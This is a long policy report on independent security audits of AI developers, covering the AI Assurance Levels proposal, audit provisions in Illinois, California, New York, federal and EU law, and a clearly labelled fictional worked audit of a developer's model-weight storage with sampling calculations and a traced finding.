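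Random checks still won't find the one copy of the weights that matters if it is in one of the 400 locations nobody opened or isn't on the list. A bigger team would help, but qualified reviewers are scarce. METR already has a team for Anthropic and two assessments planned at OpenAI. If the companies bar reviewers from working inside both at once, METR will need separate people for each.

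## What audit laws and assurance levels let auditors see

The reviewers inside OpenAI and Anthropic saw what each company agreed to show them. A law can limit that choice, and in 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of large AI developers. Requiring an audit does not settle how thorough it must be, so researchers have proposed a scale of thoroughness.

### Four levels of assurance

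An assurance level is a stated degree of confidence in an audit's conclusion, based on how much the auditor checked independently. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of leading developers. Each level adds to the access auditors have at the level below.

| Level | Access | Reliance on the company's word | Protection against deception | Ready, as estimated in January 2026 |
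|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months with several versions of one system, plus some internal documents | Heavy | Almost none | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months with safety documents, samples of logs, past incidents and staff from several departments | Conclusions rest mainly on direct evidence | Catches carelessness and selective reporting, but not sustained concealment | Early to mid-2026 |
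| AAL-3, high | Years with full access to models and detailed logs, and authority to examine any system or decision | Auditors verify every important claim | Catches most concealment | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous access for several independent teams, with tamper-evident logs and hardware checks | Auditors assume the company may cheat | Aims to catch even well-funded deception | Possibly late 2027 |

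If a developer claimed that only 20 people could copy its weights, an AAL-1 auditor would read the policy and largely accept the developer's word that staff follow it. At AAL-2, the auditor would compare the policy with a sample of logs and interview the security team. An AAL-3 auditor could watch the logs all year and follow a suspicious entry into any system. At AAL-4, the auditor would also consider that the developer might have doctored the logs.

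Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for leading AI systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They consider AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at present, and their dates for both assume heavy investment in the methods soon. They roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 several million dollars a year. Even the AAL-2 estimate is small for a company that spends $78 million or more on training a model.

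Higher levels also require auditors to be more independent of the developer. At AAL-1, auditors only need to disclose conflicts of interest. At AAL-2, they must wait before moving between the industry and audit work, and at AAL-3 someone other than the developer must pay them.

Data security is only one of the risks the scale covers, so the scale is an imperfect fit for an audit of weight security. Auditors at the upper levels can inspect a model's internals, including its weights, which helps them study its behaviour. A security auditor rarely needs that access and would want only the AAL-3 authority over systems and logs.

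The scale's emphasis on the whole company is more useful. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor can correctly assess the system they examined and still misjudge the company. For instance, the main product may be well protected while the developer has sent customised weights to a customer's data centre.

### Whether a higher level needs a visit

The level descriptions mention inspections of buildings only at AAL-4, where auditors make short-notice and unannounced visits and take some hardware apart to look for tampering. An AAL-3 auditor may examine any area of concern, which presumably includes a server room, but the description does not require the auditor to visit one.

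Up to AAL-3, then, the scale mostly measures the depth of the evidence. An audit could earn the label "high assurance" without anyone testing physical security. This is surprising because the same paper lists computing hardware as one of three things every lead auditor should understand, and warns that physical access to it could be a weak point. Conversely, touring every data centre would add little to an AAL-1 audit if the auditor took the company's logs on trust.

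Site visits are unavoidable at AAL-4 because the auditor assumes that the developer might tamper with the equipment it controls. Logs, shared screens and video all reach a remote auditor through that equipment, so somebody independent has to inspect it in person. At the lower levels, an auditor should report both the assurance level and the places visited, since readers can't work out either one from the other.

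### Illinois, California and New York

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists the votes as 110 to 0 in the state House and 52 to 5 in the Senate.

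The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act and assesses its internal controls for compliance. The Act requires the developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document on how it manages catastrophic risks. According to LegiScan's summary, the framework must cover cybersecurity. The audit should therefore cover protection of the model weights, but probably not a leak of licensed medical records, which would rarely cause a catastrophe.

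A developer that promises little can easily pass an audit against its own framework. Anthropic's security standard, for example, excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats it covers. If its framework under the Act did the same, an auditor could find full compliance without checking whether such an insider could steal the model weights.

California and New York also require developers to publish frameworks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' laws as sharing a core template, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that neither California nor New York has Illinois's audit requirement. The law firm Akerman adds that neither state yet has a clear way to verify that developers follow their frameworks. New York's law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January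 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

California passed two more laws in September 2026, but they regulate auditors rather than developers. SB 813 creates a state designation for "independent verification organisations", which assess the risks of AI systems. The enacted text, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), states that no developer has to hire one. AB 1405, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), sets up a register of AI auditors and rules for their work.

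| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers have an audit? | Yes, every year | No | No | No |
| Who may do it? | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | Organisations that the state designates | Auditors on the state register | – |
| Is security in scope? | Yes, through the developer's framework | Not specifically | If state law requires the control | No outside check |
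| What may the auditor see? | All materials reasonably necessary | No guaranteed access | No guaranteed access | – |
| What comes out? | A summary and a redacted report | Reports on the verifiers' own methods, not on developers | Details of auditors; the audit report goes to the company | The developer's framework |
| When does it start? | 1 January 2028 at the earliest | State criteria due by 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 | 1 January 2027 |

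Under an earlier version of SB 813, a developer that obtained a voluntary certificate for its model would have had a presumption of reasonable care if someone sued over harm the model caused. The final law makes an audit relevant to such a case but not conclusive. This is fairer to the person suing, who might otherwise have to overcome a presumption based on a shallow audit, but it gives developers less reason to invite a deep one.

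In Illinois, the developer must publish its summary and redacted report within 30 days and send them to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, according to the technology vendor Carahsoft. The developer must also keep the full report while it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward. But the law firm DLA Piper (2026) finds no provision that gives a state body an explicit right to see the full report. If the developer redacts the finding that an old cluster has no alarms, officials may never learn of it.

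### Who may be an auditor

Illinois requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", which includes experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the audit's result, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. An expert in model safety may know little about locks or storage systems, so a firm could qualify without being very good at auditing data security.

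California's AB 1405 has more detailed rules. Auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work, and an individual may not seek a job with the company during the audit. Anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit while working for the company has to wait 12 months before auditing it. An earlier version also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit, but the final law dropped this, so an auditor can seek a job there as soon as the audit ends.

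Registration is weak evidence of quality. The auditor gives the state its contact details, its certifications and a description of its methods, and receives a number that it must display in its advertisements. The state must publish a statement that registration is not an endorsement. Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence rules by following their profession's rules instead. SB 813 goes further. Its criteria will cover expertise and independence, and the state will be able to suspend an organisation for reasons that include lapses in its own cybersecurity. Brundage and colleagues propose going further still, with graded accreditation for auditors and a body that audits them and can withdraw their accreditation.

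Financial independence is also hard to define for AI audits, because an auditor can depend on a developer even if the two do not share owners. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the website of the senator who wrote SB 813, reports that METR accepted roughly $400,000 of free computing from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation and used it to run a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. The Illinois rule might well allow such a gift if the gift did not depend on the auditor's conclusions, even though the auditor would be relying on the company for its main tool. An auditor of access logs would face the same problem if it could analyse them only with the developer's software.

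### The federal bill and the White House Accord

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would extend audits nationwide. The bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), so it is not yet binding.

The bill has two tiers. A "large" developer is one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. It would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own framework, which must cover protecting unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer or changes. A "very large" developer is one with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. It would also need continuing assessment by a government-licensed organisation, with a report at least every six months.

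The second tier is much stronger for four reasons:

- The assessor judges whether the framework is *adequate*, so a developer cannot pass by promising little.
- The developer's security rules for the assessor must be reasonable and "narrowly tailored".
- The assessor must describe any material limit on its access in the report.
- The government receives the report at the same moment as the developer, which leaves no time to soften it.

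In the lower tier, the developer may forbid the auditor from taking notes or removing documents. The bill is unclear about how much of the yearly audit the government would see. One provision gives officials the redacted report, while another requires developers to send officials an unredacted copy of any publication the developers have redacted. Congress would need to settle which provision applies.

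On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies promised to accept outside auditors without waiting for Congress, and could appoint them more than a year before Illinois requires any. But the accord is voluntary, so a developer that kept its auditor out of the server room would not be breaking any law.

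### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act (2024) gives a public authority, rather than an auditor the developer hires, the power to investigate. Developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

Under Article 91, the European Commission can demand documents and other information from these developers. If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through an interface, the source code or other technical means. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, on developers that refuse. These are strong powers to obtain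 information, but neither article mentions entering a data centre.

Developers can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code calls for a register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, which an auditor could check for completeness. It also provides for independent outside security reviews where the risks require them. Signatories may use other measures that achieve the same aims, so an auditor cannot assume that the register exists.

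Article 74(5) of the Act allows market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police products, to use two of their existing powers remotely: making unannounced on-site inspections and physical checks, and obtaining and examining product samples. The article does not explain how an official would carry out an on-site inspection remotely.

These national bodies supervise AI *systems*, such as a program that ranks job applicants. Only the Commission enforces the duties on developers of general-purpose models, so Article 74(5) does not let a national inspector check how a developer stores its weights. As a partial exception, when the same company makes both the model and a system built on it, Article 75 gives the Commission's AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority, but those powers are for checking the system.

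### Flexible terms or guaranteed access

Developers have good reasons to want some control over an audit. Brundage and colleagues favour deep access but accept that it could expose trade secrets and security-sensitive material to leaks or theft, and that secrets could spread between companies that share an auditor. Legislators amended SB 315 during debate to address concerns from Anthropic and others about auditors' qualifications, the audit's contents and the protection of proprietary information, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*.

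Business groups also argue that mandatory rules have come too early. A witness for the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" because AI auditing lacks objective standards, and warned that a register of auditors without such standards would encourage poor audits, according to Citizen Portal. Sen. McNerney's office presents the voluntary and flexible design of his law, SB 813, as an advantage. The law firm Wilson Sonsini thinks mandatory audits could make Illinois's law more vulnerable to a federal challenge than California's and New York's laws.

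Supporters of mandatory audits reply by comparing them to audits of company accounts. At the same California hearing, Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition said that "businesses would not work without audited financial statements". Brundage and colleagues object that developers now negotiate each review privately and can strongly influence its timing, scope and publication. A developer with poor security has the most to gain from that influence.

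The concern about standards is reasonable for data security, where RAND says its own lists of measures are not a complete standard. But it better supports writing a standard than letting each developer decide what its auditor sees. Confidentiality is a stronger reason to control how an auditor sees evidence than to withhold it. For example, a developer might insist that the auditor read the storage logs on a company laptop in a locked room, but it would need a much better reason to refuse access to them.

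Brundage and colleagues suggest secure environments in which the auditor cannot carry secrets out and the company cannot watch or influence the tests. Stopping the company from doing so may be difficult. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried software that protects both sides, but only on small systems that customers do not use. If a company refuses access without an adequate reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse conclusion. Similarly, incomplete testing already counts as non-compliance under the payment-card rules.

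A law could guarantee what the auditor may examine and let the developer propose the safest way to show it. The upper tier of the federal bill comes fairly close to this.

### Entry, samples and notice

Suppose a developer covered by the Illinois law lists 40 servers that hold its weights, 30 of them in a hall rented from a cloud provider. In 2028, its auditor asks to enter the hall unannounced and choose ten servers.

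The right to see "materials" clearly covers server logs but arguably not entry to a locked hall. The duty to give access also falls on the developer, whose lease may not allow visitors. The U.S. House of Representatives bill is better worded because it adds records, personnel and systems, so an auditor could insist on interviewing an engineer or watching a test. Even so, a company could claim that providing a login counts as giving access to a system.

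The bill mentions work on the premises as one of the restrictions a developer may impose. The developer could require the auditor to read documents at its office, but the bill would give the auditor no clear right to go anywhere else in the building. An auditor might spend a week in a meeting room without anyone looking at a server, and still truthfully describe the work as on-site.

Which servers an auditor can sample depends on what "reasonably necessary" means. The developer might offer ten servers of its own choosing and argue that the other 30 have identical settings. An auditor should reject this, because the sample is meant to test whether the settings match. Illinois also requires audits to follow generally accepted standards and best practices, which would support the auditor. If the developer still refuses, the auditor needs a quick way to settle the dispute, for which Brundage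 and colleagues propose independent mediation.

The weakest point of these laws and assurance levels is the advance notice they allow. The federal bill provides for "timely" access, which a company could reasonably interpret as access within three days, enough time to remove stray copies of the weights. Only the EU's product rules and the AAL-4 proposal clearly provide for surprise visits. The EU rules do not cover the storage of a model's weights, and nobody can yet carry out the AAL-4 proposal in full.

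The penalties affect how hard a developer would resist giving auditors access. Unlike the IRS, Illinois has no data to withhold, so it relies on fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A large developer could easily afford a first fine, which would be about as much as the price of an AAL-2 audit. The federal bill counts each day of a continuing violation separately, so refusing access for 90 days could cost up to $90 million.

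California's AB 1405 requires a registered auditor to describe any material gaps in the evidence, systems or access available. A reader of the report would therefore learn if no auditor had entered a rented data hall, but the law only requires the auditor to give the report to the company.

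## A combined audit of an AI developer, worked through

An auditor working under any of these laws would still have to decide which tests to do remotely and which to do on site. The earlier cases partly answer this question. In nearly all of them, the auditor starts from a list that the audited organisation wrote, but the cases differ in most other respects.

| Case | Source of authority | Notice | Duration | Main evidence |
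|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRS safeguard reviews | The IRS can stop sending data | About four months | Remote tests, then about a week on site | Watched scans and tours |
| Payment-card assessments | The bank or card brand that receives the report | Agreed in advance | Not fixed | Anything as convincing as a visit |
| Health-record desk audits | Federal law, with little follow-up | Ten business days | Not fixed | Uploaded documents |
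| Embedded reviews at AI developers | The developer's consent | Agreed in advance | Six days to three weeks so far | Code, transcripts and interviews |
| Illinois audits from 2028 | Fines | Not fixed | Yearly | Materials the auditor reasonably needs |

Auditors rarely have both strong authority and deep access. The health auditors acted under a federal law but read only documents, and the reviewers at OpenAI saw internal code only because the company agreed. An auditor who wants both at an AI developer currently has to get them by contract.

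The audit below assumes such a contract. It combines methods from these cases, but it is not an established standard, and nobody has tried it as a whole. The developer, Northmere, is fictional, as are its numbers, staff and incidents.

### Northmere and its data-flow map

Northmere has 20 sites: eight data halls that hold model weights, ten offices, one backup store, and one depot where technicians repair and retire machines. It owns three of the halls and rents three from cloud provider A and two from provider B. Provider A admits auditors if they give ten working days' notice and are escorted. Provider B does not admit customers' auditors and offers its SOC 2 report instead. Four outside suppliers provide training data.

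Under the contract, the auditor may choose every sample, make two unannounced visits and publicly report any refusal. The audit covers employees with legitimate access to the weights as well as outsiders.

Northmere's auditor first maps where the data go. For its scoping calls, the IRS asks for network administrators, software developers and the managers whose staff use the data, and it advises agencies to involve data-centre staff as early as possible. Northmere's auditor does the same and holds separate calls with both cloud providers and all four suppliers. The managers are included because they know about spreadsheets and extra exports that the network diagram leaves out.

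The map follows the weights from the training cluster to deletion, and each restricted dataset from its supplier to deletion. The auditor labels each movement with the log that should record it. If no log exists, the auditor knows before testing starts that remote auditing will reveal little about that movement.

The map also has to show people who could reach the data, even if they never open a file. The IRS counts anyone who can change or bypass a protection, including through decryption keys, as having access. By that definition, an administrator who can rewrite the rules for releasing keys belongs on Northmere's access list.

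### Ten controls

For each control, the auditor asks what a good remote test would still leave in doubt, and uses the visit to address that doubt.

| Control | Remote test | Doubt it leaves | On-site test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access rights | Watch an administrator list every account that can open the data; try a login that should fail | Several people may share one account | Ask staff at randomly chosen desks to show how they log in |
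| Encryption keys | Match each key release with an approved job and a listed machine | Somebody may hold an exported key | Inspect the key-storage hardware and count backup key cards against the register |
| Outbound transfer | Send a large dummy file and watch the speed limit and alarm | Data may leave through another connection | Trace every cable from a rack that holds weights |
| Logs | Have staff perform ten harmless actions, then look for all ten | Some machines may send no logs | Pick a machine from a rack and look for its entries |
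| Backups | Watch staff restore a dummy file | Old drives may sit outside the backup schedule | Count the drives on the shelf and match them with the inventory in both directions |
| Removable media | Watch a server reject a new, blank drive | Staff may have prepared that server | Repeat the test on machines chosen in the room |
| Entry | Match badge records with camera recordings | A door may have neither reader nor camera | Walk the perimeter, try the doors and follow an employee in |
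| Staff vetting | Draw names from the access list and read their files | Somebody may have completed a file last week | See the original files and question the staff who did the checks |
| Supplier copies | Compare both sides' delivery logs; watch the supplier list who can open the files | The supplier may have passed on a copy | Visit any shared workplace and ask who else receives files |
| Deletion | Search storage and backups for the deleted file | A disconnected drive may still hold it | Match retired drives with their records and try to read some |

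An auditor could attempt even the entry test remotely. The IRS's *Remote Assessments* (2020) describes how the agency's staff checked physical security during the pandemic without travelling, using telephone interviews, written policies, and logs of badges, keys and visitors. The agency preferred on-site reviews and did not plan to continue fully remote ones after the pandemic. Northmere's auditor requests the same logs, mainly because an unusual record can show which building to visit.

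Visits are also of limited use for some suppliers. The IRS (2021) told agencies they need not inspect contractors' homes, but must review a shared office even if staff sometimes work elsewhere. Three of Northmere's suppliers use freelancers who work at home, so the auditor tests their accounts and shared folders remotely. The fourth has a secure room for confidential projects, so the auditor visits it for one day.

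### The schedule

The timetable borrows the IRS's early scoping call and trial scans but leaves more time between the remote tests and the visits.

| Time | Work | Place |
|---|---|---|
| 90–60 days before the visits | Scoping calls and data-flow map | Remote |
| 45 days before | Trial connections; a read-only feed of logs begins | Remote |
| 40–20 days before | Tests of the ten controls | Remote |
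| 16 days before | The auditor chooses the sites and notifies provider A | Remote |
| Two working days before each visit | Northmere learns which of its own sites is next | – |
| Visit fortnight | Two teams, each with a technical and a physical-security reviewer, spend about two days per site | On site |
| End of the fortnight | Closing conference and preliminary findings | Remote |
| Following 60 days | Two unannounced half-day visits | On site |
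| Following 12 months | Repairs and retests | Wherever the fault can be checked |
| All year | Automated comparisons of logs and lists | Remote |

The gap matters because the remote results help decide where the teams go. If testing began a few days before the flight, the auditor would have little time to tell a real problem from a badly labelled machine.

During the remote stage, Northmere must deliver scan results on the day of the scan. The IRS set the same deadline, according to its *Office Hours* (2021), and its reviewers usually watched the scans run. A deadline of a few hours leaves less time to edit a file convincingly, though it does not prevent editing.

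For the unannounced part, the auditor picks two sites at random from the 15 that Northmere controls. Sites the team has already visited stay in the draw, because staff there could otherwise relax as soon as the team left. Two reviewers arrive with a signed letter and the phone number of an executive who can confirm it. The guard is right to keep them waiting while he calls.

Half a day is enough for a few simple checks. The reviewers try the doors, pick three machines from the racks, and ask to see any drive awaiting destruction. They leave long interviews and scans to the announced visits, when the right people are available.

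### Which sites to visit

Suppose three of Northmere's 20 sites have a serious fault and the auditor visits five at random. The auditor misses all three only if they are among the 15 unvisited sites. The chance of that is 15/20 × 14/19 × 13/18, or about 40%, so the auditor has about a 60% chance of finding at least one. With ten visits, the chance of missing all three falls to 10/20 × 9/19 × 8/18, or about 10%, so the chance of finding at least one is about 90%.

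These figures assume that a visit always reveals the fault. If reviewers notice it only four times out of five, the chances fall to about 50% and 80%. Ten visits have only about an 11% chance of including all three faulty sites.

Visiting five of the 20 sites would satisfy a common rule for similar sites. The International Accreditation Forum's *IAF Mandatory Document for the Audit and Certification of a Management System* (2023) applies to firms that certify organisations with many locations. It sets the minimum sample for a first audit at the square root of the number of sites, rounded up. The square root of 20 is about 4.5, so the minimum is five. At least a quarter of the sample must be random. For certifiers of information security, a more specific standard takes precedence.

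But the International Accreditation Forum allows such sampling only among sites that do very similar work. Finding no problems at an office is weak evidence that a data hall has none. If Northmere's auditor applies the square-root rule to each kind of site separately, the minimum is nine visits, to three halls, four offices, the backup store and the depot.

The auditor plans ten visits and chooses five of them for specific reasons. These include the head office, because the security team works there, and the backup store and depot, because Northmere has only one of each. The remote tests lead the auditor to add provider A's newest hall, whose SOC 2 report covers just three months, and site 14, one of Northmere's own halls, where the logs contain something odd.

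The other five are drawn at random from the remaining 15 sites. This protects the audit if Northmere has steered the auditor towards clean sites. If all five deliberate choices are clean but three of the remaining 15 sites are faulty, the random visits have a 74% chance of finding at least one of the three.

The draw selects three offices and two halls, but provider B, which owns one of the halls, refuses entry. The auditor should not replace that hall with an easier one, because the results would then not show the refusal. With only four random visits completed, the 74% falls to 64%. The report can give both numbers, which is more informative than a sentence about "limited access".

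### How many records to check

The same reasoning applies to access records. Suppose staff opened restricted datasets 200,000 times last year, and 5% of the access records lack a valid approval. A random sample of 59 records has about a 95% chance of including at least one faulty record, because the chance that all 59 have valid approvals is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%.

Even if the sample showed no faults, the full set of records could still contain many. If 1% of the records, or 2,000 in all, were faulty, a sample of 59 would miss all of them about 55% of the time. The auditor would need to sample 299 records for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

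The acceptable fault rate depends on how much harm one fault can do. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the US body that oversees company auditors, suggests that a rate of 5% or less might be reasonable when an auditor relies heavily on the sample. Unapproved views of a licensed dataset are a problem, but Northmere could probably survive a few, whereas one unapproved copy of the weights may be all a thief needs.

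Nuclear inspectors face a related problem. Krieger and Burr's *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute* explains that the International Atomic Energy Agency bases its sample sizes on the chance of finding at least one defective item when enough items are defective to supply "a significant quantity of nuclear material". A single complete copy of a model's weights is a significant quantity.

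Northmere's auditor therefore samples routine openings of datasets but checks all 31 recorded full copies of the weights. This also follows the PCAOB standard, under which auditors examine every item when they cannot justify the risk of sampling. If the approval for a copy is missing, the auditor counts that copy as a failure unless other evidence shows it was approved.

### Sites and records that nobody listed

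Both calculations assume a complete list. If Northmere has an unlisted twenty-first site, such as a rented room where a research team left a server, the auditor has no chance of selecting it, even by visiting all 20 listed sites. The auditor also can't select an occasion when someone opened a file without leaving a record.

Financial auditors have long faced this limit. The PCAOB points out that an auditor can't find omitted debts by sampling the recorded ones, and should sample something that would reveal the omitted ones, such as later payments. Northmere's auditor looks for unlisted sites by reading leases, electricity bills, security-guard contracts and the delivery addresses for servers. The auditor also compares key releases and network traffic with the access log to find unlogged access.

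These searches make stray copies more likely to be found, but they don't quantify what remains hidden. Plant inspectors have the same difficulty with pests in a shipment. Guidance from NAPPO, the North American plant-protection organisation, states that "sampling can never prove that a pest is truly absent", only that infestation is probably below some level. The auditor of an AI developer should be just as reluctant to report that no stray copies exist.

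### From an odd log entry to a verified repair

During the remote tests, the auditor compares the key log with Northmere's inventory. Every machine that receives the key to the weights should be in the inventory. One machine at site 14 received the key 23 times in August and September, although Northmere had marked the machine as retired in June.

The auditor asks two engineers about it separately. One thinks a technician gave the old machine's name to its replacement. The other has never heard of it. Names are reused often enough to make that explanation plausible, and it would mean the entry is a clerical mistake. A remote login would show what the machine reports about itself, but the auditor wants to know which physical machine is responding and what is attached to it, so the auditor adds Site 14 to the list of visits.

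Two weeks later, the technical reviewer finds the machine in its rack and confirms from the serial number that it is the old server. According to the inventory, technicians had wiped it and sent it to the depot, but it contains a compressed copy of a model from the spring. When an engineer puts a dummy file under the same protection, the file opens with only one person's approval.

The reviewer tells Northmere's head of security immediately. Before anyone deletes anything, staff disconnect the machine and save its logs, since a quick clean-up would destroy the best evidence of who had used it. The team then writes a finding:

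- **Requirement:** Northmere must list every machine that holds weights and require two approvals to open them.
- **Evidence:** 23 key releases seen remotely; the serial number, the model copy and the failed approval test seen on site.
- **Rating:** Critical.
- **Deadline:** A plan within five business days and a repair within three months.

The cause is the retirement form. Technicians closed a machine's inventory entry when they scheduled the machine for wiping, rather than after wiping it. Other sites use the same form, so the fault probably isn't confined to one hall. Under the International Accreditation Forum's rules, an organisation has to investigate whether a fault at one site affects the others, and cannot avoid the result by dropping the faulty site from the audit.

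Northmere checks all 63 machines it retired in the past year and finds two more with readable weights, both at site 9. The auditor had not planned to visit site 9, which was not in the sample. Tracing the first discrepancy to its cause revealed the problem there.

Northmere wipes the three machines and changes its software. An inventory entry now stays open until a technician records a successful wipe, and closing the entry cancels the machine's authorization to receive keys. Seven weeks after the closing conference, Northmere sends screenshots and asks the auditor to close the finding.

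The auditor tests the repair first. She watches remotely as an engineer retires a test machine, and sees its next request for the key fail. A colleague checks the three wiped machines and picks five others at the depot to check. One of the five still contains readable data, because the wiping program had stopped halfway without showing an error. Northmere corrects the program. After a second visit to the depot, the auditor closes the finding in the eleventh week.

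In its case system, the IRS distinguishes findings closed with verification from those that needed no verification. Northmere's auditor uses the same distinction but requires a retest, not just documents, for any critical or significant finding. In this case, a screenshot would have confirmed the change to the inventory software but not revealed the fault in the wiping program.

Northmere's network records show no large transfer from the old server. They would not show someone copying the model to a portable drive, though, and the server's own logs go back only five weeks. The report should state that the auditor found no evidence of theft but could not rule it out.

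### What triggers another visit

A yearly visit would be too late for some changes. Brundage and colleagues recommend combining periodic reviews of slow-moving matters with automated monitoring and extra reviews after major changes or serious incidents. Northmere's contract turns that into specific triggers for a visit:

- Northmere plans to put weights in a new building or with a new cloud provider. The visit takes place before the weights arrive.
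- A data hall changes its layout, locks or guard company.
- A drive, key card or retired machine goes missing.
- A key goes to a machine that nobody can identify within two working days.
- The log feed from a site stops for more than a day without a proven cause.
- A critical repair misses its deadline.

Other events, such as new storage software, a changed permission rule or a new model on existing machines, need only a remote retest. A new supplier gets a scoping call and a check of its accounts, plus a visit if it has a shared workplace.

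Northmere must give 45 days' notice of planned moves, the same notice the IRS requires before an agency puts tax data in a cloud service. The IRS must also give approval before a contractor passes data to a subcontractor or an agency uses live tax data in a test system. An AI developer could reasonably ask its data suppliers to seek approval in the same two situations.

A manager who knows that a missing drive will trigger an audit visit has a reason not to report it. The IRS avoids part of this problem by not telling agencies the risk scores it uses to choose its extra reviews. Northmere's auditor can detect a stopped feed or an unknown machine without being told, but may never learn about a lost drive if nobody reports it. The yearly drive count is the main protection against that.

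### Reporting what rests on which evidence

Northmere's report gives the basis for each conclusion separately, as in these extracts.

| Conclusion | Remote evidence | On-site evidence | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people approved every recorded full copy of the weights | Approvals for all 31 copies | Attempts to bypass the rule failed at two of the three halls visited; site 14 failed until repaired | The storage software changes |
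| Strangers could not reach the weights at the three halls visited | Badge logs and camera recordings | Doors, guards and racks | The layout or guard company changes |
| An accounting firm found provider B's entry controls effective | The provider's SOC 2 report | None; the provider refused entry | The period covered by the SOC 2 report ends |
| Supplier C's deletion of a medical dataset: not established | A search found no copy; the supplier signed a certificate | None | – |

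The third conclusion is deliberately narrow. Northmere's auditor did not find that provider B's guards are effective, and should not imply that they are. The evidence on supplier C is too weak for a conclusion, so the report doesn't record a pass. The payment-card rules treat inconclusive remote tests in much the same way.

The final column follows Brundage and colleagues, who want findings to include their assumptions and to lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. Without this column, a reader in December might rely on a test of software that Northmere replaced in October. The feed reports the software version, among other settings, so that the auditor knows about the replacement.

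The report also lists every place visited, who went there, and the job title of everyone interviewed. IRS reports contain similar lists, which must identify any location that a colleague inspected on the lead reviewer's behalf. In Northmere's public version, the auditor can replace addresses with "three of eight data halls", because revealing which buildings were not inspected would help a thief. The board receives the full version.

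### Where the design could fail

Cost is the most obvious objection. Northmere's audit would take roughly 280 person-days: 20 for scoping, 60 for remote tests, 40 for the announced visits, four for the unannounced ones, six for suppliers, 40 for reports and retests, and 110 for year-round monitoring. At an assumed $2,500 a day, that comes to $700,000 before travel.

Visits to Northmere's sites account for only 44 of the 280 days, or about 16%. Each visit takes four person-days, and going from five visits to ten adds about $50,000 and raises the chance of finding at least one of three faulty sites from 60% to 90%. If the budget shrinks, cutting visits would save little money and make the auditor much less likely to find a faulty site, so the auditor sets aside the money for them first.

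Northmere can also clean up before the auditors visit. It knows months ahead which fortnight they will come, so it could tidy all 20 sites, and naming each site at short notice doesn't help much against that. The log feed is more useful because it starts a month before the auditor names any site. If engineers delete 300 old files in the week before the teams arrive, the auditor can ask what they were. The auditor would still miss a clean-up on a machine that sends no logs.

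The surprise visits are a modest deterrent. With two visits among 15 sites, each site has about a 13% chance of being visited. A manager hiding a serious problem might accept those odds. More surprise visits would raise the chance, but auditors still couldn't visit rented halls unannounced unless the cloud providers agreed.

The auditor could also cause a leak. By the end of the audit, the team knows which doors don't close and which machines lack alarms, and its notes would help someone steal the weights. Northmere therefore keeps the evidence on its own systems and lends the reviewers laptops. The reviewers' accounts are read-only, expire after the audit and appear on the same access list as everyone else's. No test requires the auditor to hold the weights.

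In its remote reviews, the IRS could either watch an agency run the agency's scanner or connect an IRS scanner to the agency's network. Northmere's auditor only watches Northmere's staff run their own scanner, which creates no new way into the network and leaves the passwords with the staff. The auditor checks the scanner's settings before each run, since a badly configured scan can miss problems and give a clean result. The IRS warned that it might be unable to review isolated systems remotely, so reviewers test Northmere's isolated systems during the visits.

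Brundage and colleagues suggest AI-written summaries for material too sensitive to share directly. These could suit long incident records, but a summary may omit an important entry, so the auditor should read a random selection of the originals on site and compare them with the summaries.

Rapid change is harder to deal with. If Northmere alters its access rules 40 times a week, it will make more than 100 changes between the last remote test and the end of the visits, so the teams repeat a few remote tests while on site. Every night after that, the feed compares the access list with approvals and the key log with the inventory. Northmere also triggers a harmless test alarm each day so that the auditors can tell whether the feed is broken or just has nothing to report.

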